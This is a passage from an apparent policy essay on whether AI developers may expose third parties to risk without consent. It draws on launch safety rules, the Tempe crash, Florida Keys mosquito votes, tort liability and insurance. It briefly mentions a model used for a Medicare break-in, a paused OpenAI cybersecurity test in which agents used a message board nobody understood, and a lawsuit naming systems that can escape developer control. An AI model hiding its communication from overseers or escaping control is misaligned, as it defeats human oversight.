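These measures put the burden of protecting third parties on the people who agreed to take part. The volunteer spends weeks in a ward so that her neighbours don't have to take precautions. An AI developer could similarly keep a model with hacking abilities on its own servers and offer it only to customers who accept identity checks and close supervision. Customers who disliked the conditions could choose not to use the model.

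Waiting can do harm in this field as well, in this case to future pregnant women. The Zika emergency was over by the end of 2016, and when few people catch a disease naturally, an ordinary vaccine trial can take years to show whether the vaccine works. The panel still thought it was right to wait while the danger to bystanders was so poorly understood.

### Rocket launches

American law separates the people on a commercial spacecraft from the people underneath it. A company that sells seats has to describe the risks to passengers in writing and get their written consent, and the government doesn't certify that the spacecraft is safe for them. For everyone else, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the risk itself. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a company may launch only if

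- the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 1 in 10,000 per launch, and
- the probability that any one member of the public becomes a casualty is at most 1 in a million per launch.

A casualty is a death or a serious injury. The limits are looser for people who work at neighbouring launch sites, at 0.0002 expected casualties and an individual risk of 1 in 100,000.

The model in the hospital example gives each person a one-in-a-billion risk a year, a thousand times below the individual limit. Its collective risk is 0.05 expected deaths a year, and

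0.05 / 0.0001 = 500,

so it exceeds the collective limit five-hundredfold. The developer would have to reduce the chance of an outage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500,000 to pass. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would have approved the release.

The hospital figures count deaths per year, while the FAA counts casualties per launch. Including patients who survive an outage with serious injuries would make the developer's result worse. It's less obvious what should count as one launch. If it's a whole release that stays on sale for two years, the developer would exceed the limit a thousandfold. The developer would prefer to count each day separately, which gives 0.05/365 ≈ 0.00014 expected deaths, but even that is about 1.4 times the limit.

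The rules cover rare disasters separately. For any foreseeable failure, the company estimates how many casualties to expect if the failure happens. One way to comply is to keep that number below 0.001. The hospital outage would kill 50 people, which is 50,000 times that limit. A rocket company facing a failure that deadly could still launch if it had shown that its vehicle was reliable enough, or if it had a system for aborting the flight, often by destroying the rocket.

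An abort system is a form of monitoring, and the FAA requires much more of it than premise 3 requires of an AI developer. A rocket company has to decide in advance which readings will end the flight, and allow for both the delay between a violation and the abort and the possibility that the abort system fails. Before it flies that vehicle again, it has to resolve anything from the flight that contradicts its safety analysis. It couldn't lawfully do the equivalent of what OpenAI did in July 2026, when it resumed its cybersecurity test without understanding what its agents' message board meant.

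The limits apply to each launch, so a company can still double the total risk by launching twice as often. If companies launched 200 times a year and every launch only just met the limit, they would cause one casualty every 50 years on average. The FAA has closed a different loophole by applying the individual limit to all of a launch's hazards combined. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applied it to each hazard separately, so a launch could use up one allowance for falling debris and another for toxic gas.

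The limits also ignore benefits. If the hospital model also prevented 0.2 deaths a year, it would still fail. Ignoring benefits may be reasonable for rockets, since few people will die because a satellite wasn't launched, but it could be a serious mistake for a model that helps hospitals find flaws in their software. The launch limits are therefore not a ready-made standard for AI, but they show that a government can require a company to meet a numerical risk limit before it exposes the public. A rocket company that fails to meet the limit can't make up for it by publishing its calculation.

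When the FAA adopted these rules in 2020, no launch it had licensed had killed or seriously injured a member of the public. This good record is only limited evidence that launches stayed within the legal risk limit. Even at ten times that limit, 400 launches would be expected to cause only 0.4 casualties in total, with at least a two-in-three chance of causing none. Confidence in the limits therefore has to come mainly from the analysis behind them. The rules require that analysis to use accurate data and to produce results at least as cautious as past accidents and tests would suggest.

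### The Tempe crash and what followed

An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The company and its safety driver had agreed to the test, but Herzberg had not.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, reconstructs the seconds before the crash. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a cyclist, and never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

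The board put the driver's distraction first among the causes. But it also found that such distraction is a typical effect of supervising a machine that usually works, and that Uber had done little about it. Uber relied on the driver to monitor the car, yet it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown what drivers were doing.

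Uber could also have foreseen what Herzberg did. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and at this spot the strip between the lanes had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. Her crossing was illegal, and she had taken drugs that may have impaired her judgement, but Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". After testing the old software on a public road, Uber told the board that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

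The board also blamed Arizona for insufficient oversight. The state had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it tested cars there, and it still had none when the board finished its report 20 months after the crash. Uber had moved test cars to Arizona at the end of 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company wouldn't apply for a testing permit. The move let Uber avoid California's permit requirement, and it exposed people in Tempe to a risk that California officials had wanted to examine first.

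The board recommended that Arizona require an application that included a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to make companies' voluntary safety assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. In 2021 NHTSA took a different step and ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The most serious crashes originally had to be reported within a day. These reports help regulators find dangerous systems, but only after crashes have happened.

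Requiring a permit gives a regulator more power, because the regulator can take the permit away. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and it didn't need the company to agree that the cars were dangerous. The state said the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later agreed to pay a federal penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

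### What the other fields can measure

| Activity | Who consents | Who else is at risk | What replaces their consent | How well it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenotransplantation | The patient | Close contacts, then potentially anyone | Virus screening, lifelong monitoring, advice to contacts | No known infection of contacts, but few patients and one serious screening failure |
| Challenge trials | The volunteer | Partners, unborn children, neighbours | Isolation, a suitable location, ethics review | Strict isolation can bring the risk close to zero, but US rules set no limit |
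| Commercial spaceflight | Passengers | People on the ground | Numerical limits, a licence, flight abort | No deaths or serious injuries among the public from licensed launches by 2020 |
| Road testing | The company and its test driver | Everyone else on the road | A safety driver, and later permits and crash reports | Failed in Tempe, though California later stopped Cruise |
| AI deployment | The customer | Anyone who relies on a system that the model could damage | Mostly the developer's disclosure and monitoring | Developers have found some break-ins only after they were over |

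AI developers have a fair objection to this comparison. People in the other fields can usually estimate the risk or say who is exposed to it. Suppose 2% of a company's rockets fail, 1 in 100 failures drops debris on a populated area, and such debris causes 0.1 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties is

0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00002,

a fifth of the FAA's limit. Those numbers are invented, but engineers can check each of the real ones against past failures, models of falling debris and maps of where people live. Uber's car was driving an 11-mile loop, so the company knew roughly who might step in front of it. Researchers running a challenge trial can lock the door of the ward.

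Nobody can do this for the risk that a new model shuts down a hospital. There are few past cases to count, and the exposed group includes almost anyone who might need a hospital. Criminals also adapt to safeguards, while a rocket's chance of exploding doesn't depend on who has read its safety analysis.

So it would be unreasonable to demand that an AI developer calculate its risk as precisely as a rocket company does. But the lack of an estimate is a reason for more caution. The companies developing pig organs for transplant don't know how likely a pig virus is to start an epidemic, which could reach anyone, and they have kept their trials very small while they learn. Treating six patients instead of six million gives a virus far fewer chances to get out, though it wouldn't limit how far the virus spread afterward. This caution isn't entirely voluntary, since the FDA can stop the trials,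 as it did in 1997.

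## Whether a public can consent through a collective decision

A rocket company that meets the FAA's limits can tell the people under its flight path that an elected Congress created the agency that licensed the launch. None of them individually agreed to the risk, but a body with some claim to act for them allowed it. Under Premise 2, a developer can substitute either public disclosure or a public procedure for each person's consent, and a system card is only disclosure. The premise is much stronger if the developer in the hospital example also has public authorization, such as a statute permitting the release or a referendum in which most of the 50 million people vote yes.

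### Permission that binds the people who voted no

Collective authorisation is permission given for a group by a procedure that binds members who disagree. If a patient votes against the release and loses, the developer may still go ahead. This avoids Hansson's veto problem, but the authorisation isn't her consent, because she had no power to refuse.

The philosopher Carol Gould has argued that democratic institutions can serve as mechanisms of informed consent. Brennan (2019), in *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent*, replies that democracies can't be mechanisms of any kind of consent. Brennan seems right that "consent" is the wrong word. A woman who votes against a new parking charge doesn't consent to it by losing. She still has to pay because the council could legitimately settle the matter for everyone without unanimous agreement.

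Wong separates two questions that people tend to merge when they talk about public consent: whether a decision, or the institution that made it, is legitimate, and what justification people owe to the individuals they put at risk. Wong thinks they owe those individuals a justification even when the project is legitimate in general. Legitimate institutions can also make illegitimate decisions. Wong describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer under which a decision about geoengineering is legitimate if legitimate political institutions make it, represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. By that standard, a parliament couldn't legitimise a release just by outvoting the patients.

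So even the strongest version of premise 2 gives the developer only part of a justification. A fair vote addresses a patient's complaint that a private company made the decision for her, which is most of the complaint on Maheshwari and Nyholm's account. But she could still complain that she bears the risk for other people's benefit. Somebody would then have to tell her why the release was worth the risk, and the fact that she lost the vote doesn't explain that.

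### Votes weighted by what people stand to lose

The philosopher Jukka Varelius has defended a procedure closer to consent, which he calls collective informed consent. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate in group decisions. Where it isn't, each person's say should depend on how much she has at stake, so someone who could lose her life has more say than someone who could lose a convenience. Owning something wouldn't always give a person a veto. For example, a landowner with no use for a field couldn't keep out people who could survive only by using it.

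Weighting votes by stakes suits the hospital example better than giving everyone one vote, because a million customers could outvote 10,000 patients on ventilators. But somebody has to measure the stakes. If votes depended on risk alone and only those patients were at risk of dying, nobody else would have a vote, including people whose diseases the model might help cure. If benefits count too, the weights depend on the same estimates of risk and benefit that people were arguing about, and the developer supplies most of those estimates.

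### The mosquito votes in the Florida Keys

In 2016 the British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small community near Key West. Nearly all the insects were male, and most of their offspring would die young, which should have reduced the local population of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. The FDA had found the trial safe, but many residents objected. According to Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, the local mosquito control district then put the trial to two non-binding votes. The countywide ballot asked about "an effectiveness trial in Monroe County, Florida, using genetically modified mosquitoes", as quoted in CBS Miami's *GMO Mosquito Release Favored In The Florida Keys*. The other ballot used nearly the same wording but named Key Haven as the site, according to the text in ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using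 GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016).

Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, gives the results:

| Electorate | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe County | 23,218 | 16,912 | 58% for |
| Key Haven | 224 | 419 | 65% against |

Key Haven's residents and the county as a whole both had a claim to decide. The mosquitoes fly only a few hundred yards in their lives, according to Scientific American's *Florida Keys Voters Split on Genetically Modified Mosquito Trial*, so hardly anyone outside Key Haven would have come across one. But the whole county had an interest in finding out whether the method worked, because dengue had infected at least 88 people in the area in an outbreak that began in 2009.

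Key Haven's 643 votes equalled only 1.6% of the county's, so its residents could hardly have affected the county result. Under a rule like Varelius's, each Key Haven vote would have needed about 33 times the normal weight to overturn the county's majority of 6,306:

6,306 / (419 − 224) ≈ 32.3.

Giving that much weight to people who would have had the insects in their gardens isn't absurd, though it would be harder to defend if the trial was as safe as the FDA thought.

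Most of the district's five board members had promised to follow the public vote, but there were two votes, and the promise didn't settle which to follow. KFF Health News reported that the chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety and that he expected the board to find another site. The board approved its contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that officials approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys.

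Moving the trial partly respected both results. An AI developer usually can't offer a similar compromise, because criminals could use its model to attack a hospital anywhere. If everyone at risk should take part in the decision, it would require a larger electorate than any that exists.

### Majorities and defaults

Even the county's 58% vote for the trial came from a minority of its registered voters, about 42% of the 54,749 listed in the official results, *General 2016* (2016). Most people accept that sort of result for a new school or road. It's less clear that it is enough to justify exposing a minority to a risk of death, and one could reasonably ask for 60% or two-thirds.

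But the effect of a higher threshold depends more on what happens when neither side reaches it than on the exact percentage. A release that needed 60% approval would be blocked with 58% in favour. If a ban needed 60% instead, the developer could release its model with 58% of the public against it.

There is a good argument for making refusal the default when a mistake would be permanent. If voters wrongly reject a model, they can approve it the next year, but they can't get downloadable weights back after wrongly approving their release. This doesn't settle every case, since people may die during that year of diseases the model could have helped treat. A simple majority seems enough to approve a model that would probably save lives and that the developer can withdraw.

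### What the voters would have to know

Häggström thinks democratic consent to advanced AI would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition held. Besides the risk of catastrophe, he expects that AI companies will wreak havoc in the labour market and transform the whole of society even if their plans succeed, and he thinks doing so without clear democratic consent would be an injustice.

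The Condorcet jury theorem supports the demand for informed voters. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of finding it. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. But if each voter's chance is 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The result also depends on the voters' independence. If they all rely on one system card and the card is wrong, they are likely to be wrong together, and adding voters doesn't help.

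The theorem doesn't cover questions of value, such as how much risk a cheaper service is worth. To decide those questions, voters at least need to know what they would be accepting. In the hospital example, they would need to know the risk figures that real system cards leave out, who would benefit, and what would happen if they said no, but they wouldn't have to understand how the model works.

Goodman's comment about Key Haven shows how an information requirement could be abused. The losing side can always claim that the voters didn't understand, and an official who overrules every vote he considers ill-informed is making the decision himself.

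The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls are one response to public ignorance. Organisers recruit a random, representative sample of the population, who deliberate about a question and then vote. The result is supposed to show what the whole public would decide if it were informed. Fishkin compares this to informed consent in medicine.

Keren argues in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* that a finding about what an informed public would consent to is at most evidence about which decision is best, and has no authority of its own. Doctors may follow what an unconscious patient would have wanted, even against her interests, because this respects her values about her own life. Officials who do the same for a whole community might sacrifice some people's interests to other people's values.

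Keren's other objection is that a majority's opinions may not fit together. His example uses abstract propositions, but it works equally well for an AI release:

| | The model could shut down a hospital | If it could, nobody should release it | Nobody should release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three people holds consistent views, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. A pollster who asked them about the danger could report that the public wants the model stopped, while one who asked about the release could report the opposite.

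Keren thinks actual democratic decisions are different because a community commits itself by making them. A legislature could therefore use a deliberative poll by agreeing in advance to follow the result, but the authority would come from the legislature's decision.

### Taking approval back

Oxitec's mosquitoes didn't reach the Florida Keys until 2021, and by then the company had replaced the strain it proposed in 2016 with a newer one. *NO GMO MOSQUITOES*, an online petition, demanded a new vote to be held in November 2020, but the board approved a new agreement in August 2020. Oxitec's web page *FLORIDA KEYS* cites the 2016 vote, in which 31 of 33 precincts were in favour, as evidence of overwhelming support.

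The planned release had also grown since 2016, when it was three million males. The Center for Food Safety (2021), which campaigned against the trial, put the new maximum at a billion insects over two years, more than 300 times as many. It also complained that residents didn't learn which places were involved until the Friday before the releases.

The 2016 ballot questions didn't specify a strain or number of insects, so Oxitec could claim that the wording covered the new trial. But people who voted yes would naturally have been thinking of the trial then in the news, which was planned for Key Haven. One Key Largo resident wrote to Keys Weekly that she did not consent and had "no way to opt out". The 2016 vote is a weak answer to her because it was five years old and concerned a smaller trial of a different strain. A recent vote on the actual proposal would have been a fair answer.

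AI companies replace their models much faster than Oxitec replaced its mosquitoes. If a legislature approved "frontier models" in general, developers could use that approval for systems nobody had imagined when it was given. The approval should therefore state which abilities and forms of release it covers, and expire so that developers have to ask again. As long as a model runs on the developer's own servers, a new majority can also order it withdrawn.

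### People without a vote

The 50 million people in the hospital example might live in more than one country. A vote in Congress could not have authorised the Medicare break-in on behalf of Australians. Each country could decide for its own residents, but if the risk crosses borders, letting every country block the release would bring back the veto problem, with governments in place of individuals. Until governments reach an agreement, a developer's home country could at least refuse to accept a risk to foreigners that it wouldn't accept for its own citizens.

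Children can't vote either, and future people can't take part in the decision at all. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that appeals to the consent of future generations rest on philosophical confusion, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict heritable genetic changes. If that's right, it would also be a mistake to object to an AI release because future people haven't agreed to it.

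People can harm a child who doesn't exist yet, for example by burying poison where a school will later stand. Today's voters can't waive that child's claim not to be poisoned. They have to consider the interests of people who can't vote, even when a large majority supports the decision.

### When Congress passes no law

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI and that President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves. A developer could argue that this amounts to permission. In a free country, people may do what the law doesn't forbid, and they can open a bakery or publish a computer program without an act of Congress. Lawmakers have heard many warnings about AI, often from the developers themselves, and choosing not to regulate it can be a considered decision. Voters who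 disagree can replace them. In the 2026 midterms, control of Congress passed to the Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI.

This is a good argument that the developer isn't breaking the law. It doesn't show that the public has authorised the risk, because an act can be legal without Congress having authorised it.

Congress can also fail to pass a law that most of its members want, because 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill. Congress's silence also does not meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, since no developer has to put a proposed release before Congress and invite objections.

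Lawmakers also lacked information. Members of Congress who passed no law in July 2026 can't have decided to tolerate the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI didn't tell even the Australian government about it until September. And if inaction authorises a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, it also authorises one with a 1 in 10 chance, so lawmakers' inaction doesn't show what they think of either risk.

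A vote against a specific ban, after hearings at which developers had to present their evidence, would come much closer to authorisation. A statute that permits releases under stated conditions would be better still.

### Polls, open letters and the 2026 elections

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement didn't specify how to measure this buy-in. In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who might agree later with people who never would, so even proof of safety would leave some of the 64% opposed.

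The results of later polls depend heavily on the question. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, told a Newsweek event that AI came last, at 1%, in a survey of what had driven people's votes in the 2026 midterms. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026), based on exit polls of thousands of voters, reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half. These findings can both be true, because someone may care a lot about data centres and still name the cost of living as the main reason for their vote.

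Voters' party preferences are no easier to interpret. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trusted more to handle AI. Yet CBS News found that opposition to data centres helped Democratic candidates.

Clearer poll results still wouldn't authorise a release. People who answer a poll know that their answers will have no direct effect, and nobody elected them to decide for everyone else. For the same reasons, public opposition in a poll doesn't oblige a developer to stop. It does weaken a developer's argument that people would agree to the risk if asked. CBS News reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, so a developer making that argument would have to explain why those voters would agree anyway.

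Open letters, such as the October 2025 statement and the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", have even less authority because the signatories choose themselves. Roen reports that a petition against the Key Haven mosquito trial collected more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Florida Keys. Signatures can show that people care and help persuade a legislature, but most of that petition's signatories can't have lived in the Keys.

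The 2026 midterms were a real decision, but they didn't meet Häggström's standard either. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas were among the candidates who made data centres central to their campaigns, and both won. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, told the Newsweek event that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. That feeling is understandable, but a legislature can't use it to decide which models to allow.

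In local ballots, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 contests. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) calls these measures the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot, and reports that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules. These votes have an authority that polls lack, but they were about where to build data centres. A town that keeps out a data centre can still have its hospital attacked by people using models that run elsewhere.

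## Liability, insurance and court orders in place of consent

If an outage kills a patient who had no say over the release, her family can still sue. The law deals with many risks this way. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission to pass them, but a careless driver who hits one has to pay. Perhaps a developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused wouldn't need anyone's consent.

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished requiring permission before an act from requiring payment after it. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing unless its holder agrees, at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or damage it but must then pay compensation, in an amount set by a court or other public body. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a private buyer, but a government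 that wants to build a road through her home can take it without her consent if it compensates her.

Their main argument for liability rules is that bargaining can be hopeless. If 1,000 people each own a piece of a field that a nearby town wants for a park, any one of them can refuse to sell unless the town pays a very high price. Bargaining is even harder with accidents, because a driver would have to reach a deal in advance with everyone he might hit. This is Hansson's veto problem, and a liability rule solves it. In the hospital example, none of the 50 million people could block the release, but the families of those who died would receive compensation.

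### What payment leaves out

A New York case from 1970, *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, shows what people give up under a liability rule. Neighbours of a cement plant near Albany sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. The state's highest court agreed that they had been wronged. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000, so the court ordered the plant to stop unless it paid them that sum. A dissenting judge objected that the company could now go on harming its neighbours for a fee.

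The neighbours couldn't refuse, and they couldn't bargain for a share of what the plant was worth to its owners. Nozick made a similar complaint about letting people cross others' boundaries as long as they pay, because compensation that leaves the victim only as well off as before gives all the gains from the exchange to the other side.

Compensation in place of consent may be tolerable for damaged property. A hospital that receives the full cost of new computers has little left to complain about. But a patient who has died can't be compensated, and her family may not feel that money makes up for any of their loss.

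A duty to pay for harm makes it more defensible for a developer to impose a risk, although it doesn't amount to permission. Endörfer's farmer, Jeb, would be much better off with compensation for his arm than with 50 cents beforehand. Liability also makes the developer take other people's losses into account. In the hospital example, the developer would expect to pay $500,000 a year, so it would release the model only if it valued the release at more than that. All of this depends on the developer actually paying.

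### Who has assumed the risk

A developer that gets sued may argue assumption of risk, the defence that someone who knowingly and voluntarily accepted a danger can't claim damages when it hurts them. In a 1929 New York case, a young man had stepped onto the Flopper, a moving belt at a Coney Island amusement park, and broken his kneecap when he fell. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the timorous may stay at home" and rejected the claim because falling over was the whole attraction.

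If the belt had thrown him into somebody walking past the park, the defence wouldn't have worked against the passer-by, who never got on. A customer who signs a developer's terms likewise gives up only their own claims.

Someone who reads the system card doesn't thereby assume the risk, because that defence requires a voluntary choice as well as knowledge. A woman who hears on the radio that there are drunk drivers about, and walks home anyway, can still sue a drunk driver who hits her. If the driver broadcast the warning himself, it may help her prove that the harm was foreseeable, which victims often have to do.

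### Strict liability

Accident victims normally have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when nobody has settled what reasonable care is for a frontier model and most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. English judges imposed it in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) on a mill owner whose reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine, and American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

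The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, gives two conditions for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Anthropic's admission that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate would help a plaintiff show the first. The second depends on whether the activity is described as using chatbots, which millions of people do, or as training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do.

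Courts have been cautious about adding to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner refused to impose it on a manufacturer whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway car near Chicago. He reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, and that the category covers dangerous activities, not dangerous substances. A developer could make much the same argument about a model that becomes dangerous only when a criminal uses it.

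An Alaska Supreme Court decision is an awkward precedent for that defence. In 1973 thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide their theft, and the blast damaged buildings miles away. The court held the companies that kept the explosives strictly liable, although the thieves had acted deliberately, because thefts of this kind are part of what makes storing explosives dangerous. A developer that has told the public that criminals may use its model to break into hospitals is in a somewhat similar position. The cases differ because most people use language models for everyday tasks such as writing emails, and explosives have no comparable everyday use.

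The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. One objection is that a developer would pay for the harm it causes without being able to charge for all the good it does. If the model in the hospital example prevents 0.2 deaths a year and causes 0.05, the developer owes $500,000 a year for the deaths it causes and receives nothing for preventing deaths valued at $2 million. A company that expected only a small profit from the release might cancel it, and more people would die. That is perhaps a reason to subsidise such a model, but it's hard to see why the families of the people it kills should fund the subsidy by going without compensation.

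### When the developer can't pay

Strict liability doesn't help if the developer has no money. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment proof problem in a 1986 article. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is

1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected cost is

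1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

A safety measure that costs $5 million and halves the risk would spare the public $50 million in expected harm. It would save the company just $500,000, so a company that cares only about money won't buy it.

Larger developers have more to lose. Investors expected Anthropic to be worth over $1 trillion, which is ten times the harm in this example. But a company can't pay victims with its share price, and a disaster on that scale would probably destroy much of its value. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested.

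Other victims will never find the company that harmed them. A family would have to show that the crime depended on this model rather than on a rival's or the criminal's own skill, so a company could use the argument that others would release anyway as a defence in court. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug couldn't tell which manufacturer had made it. The court let them recover damages from the manufacturers according to market share. Courts might do the same for AI, but this would only help victims who know that AI was involved. Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't searched its records. In Häggström's extinction case, there would be no plaintiffs or courts left.

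### Paying before the harm

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance before they deploy, as drivers must in most places. The insurer pays even if the company goes bankrupt. A fair premium for the company above would be $100 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $50 million, so the $5 million safety measure would clearly be worth buying. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards.

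Relying on insurance requires an insurer that can estimate the risk and afford the loss. There may not be one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns that a catastrophe might be too much for the whole insurance industry, and that insurers may also lack expertise. More data on near misses might give insurers that expertise, but capacity is a harder problem because insurers rely on most of their customers not claiming at once, and a catastrophe could hit all of them.

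The passage is a company's warning about a possibility that insurers haven't confirmed. If it is true, a law requiring full cover would amount to a ban, since no developer could buy the policy. The people in the hospital now carry the uninsured risk without being paid a premium for it, which is a reason not to dismiss such a law as absurd.

Private insurers in the United States wouldn't cover the worst nuclear accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today operators carry about $500 million of private insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

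Pooling gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety, which would be useful among AI developers that distrust one another. The cap is less attractive because a disaster can cost far more. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, over ten times the American pool. With $100 billion of harm and a $16 billion limit, developers would face only 16% of the expected cost, and victims and taxpayers would bear the rest. Cristian Trout (2024) nevertheless recommends a similar scheme for frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. Victims would get some money without having to prove fault, which may be worth more to them than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company.

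Weil has a different way of charging for disasters that nobody could pay for afterwards. He would let courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose the $1 billion company also has a 1 in 2 chance each year of causing minor damage through the same kind of failure. If it has to pay an extra $200 million each time, its expected cost is

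1/2 × $200 million = $100 million a year,

which matches the harm it risks, and it can afford the bill. OpenAI's Medicare breach, which did little damage but might have exposed patients' records, is the sort of case Weil's proposal suits.

The method only works if near misses are fairly common. If they happened once in 20 years, each award would have to be $2 billion, and the company would be insolvent again. A jury would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which even developers can't do with any confidence. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and a $200 million award for $1 million of damage would be 200 times the compensation.

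Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, went furthest. In a 2023 essay he argued that in a saner world AI companies would have to buy "apocalypse insurance", with premiums so sensitive to their behaviour that recklessness would be unaffordable. He didn't expect any government to require it. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would cost

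8,000 expected deaths × $10 million = $80 billion.

At Aaronson's 2%, the price would be $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times annual world output, so the scheme would amount to a prohibition. Since nobody would be left to make a claim, people would have to be paid beforehand, at $10 each in the first case. That is still a liability rule, because a person who would rather avoid the risk than have the $10 can't refuse the exchange.

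### Asking a court to stop the developers

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. It gives stronger protection than damages, and courts usually use it to enforce a property rule. They generally grant one when money would come too late or wouldn't make up for the harm. Florida made that argument when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging "irreparable injury to the public for which there is no adequate remedy at law" (Route Fifty, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026).

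The four non-profit groups that sued on 12 November 2026 want an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two concern research towards AI that improves itself and towards AI with general or superhuman intelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The groups also say that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with a right the whole public shares, such as health.

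The law is suited to plaintiffs who want a court to halt an activity, since private parties can't get damages under it. But plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. Swenson reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies threaten. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The case therefore depends partly on the budgets of four charities, although the people with the most at stake are patients and others who could get hurt.

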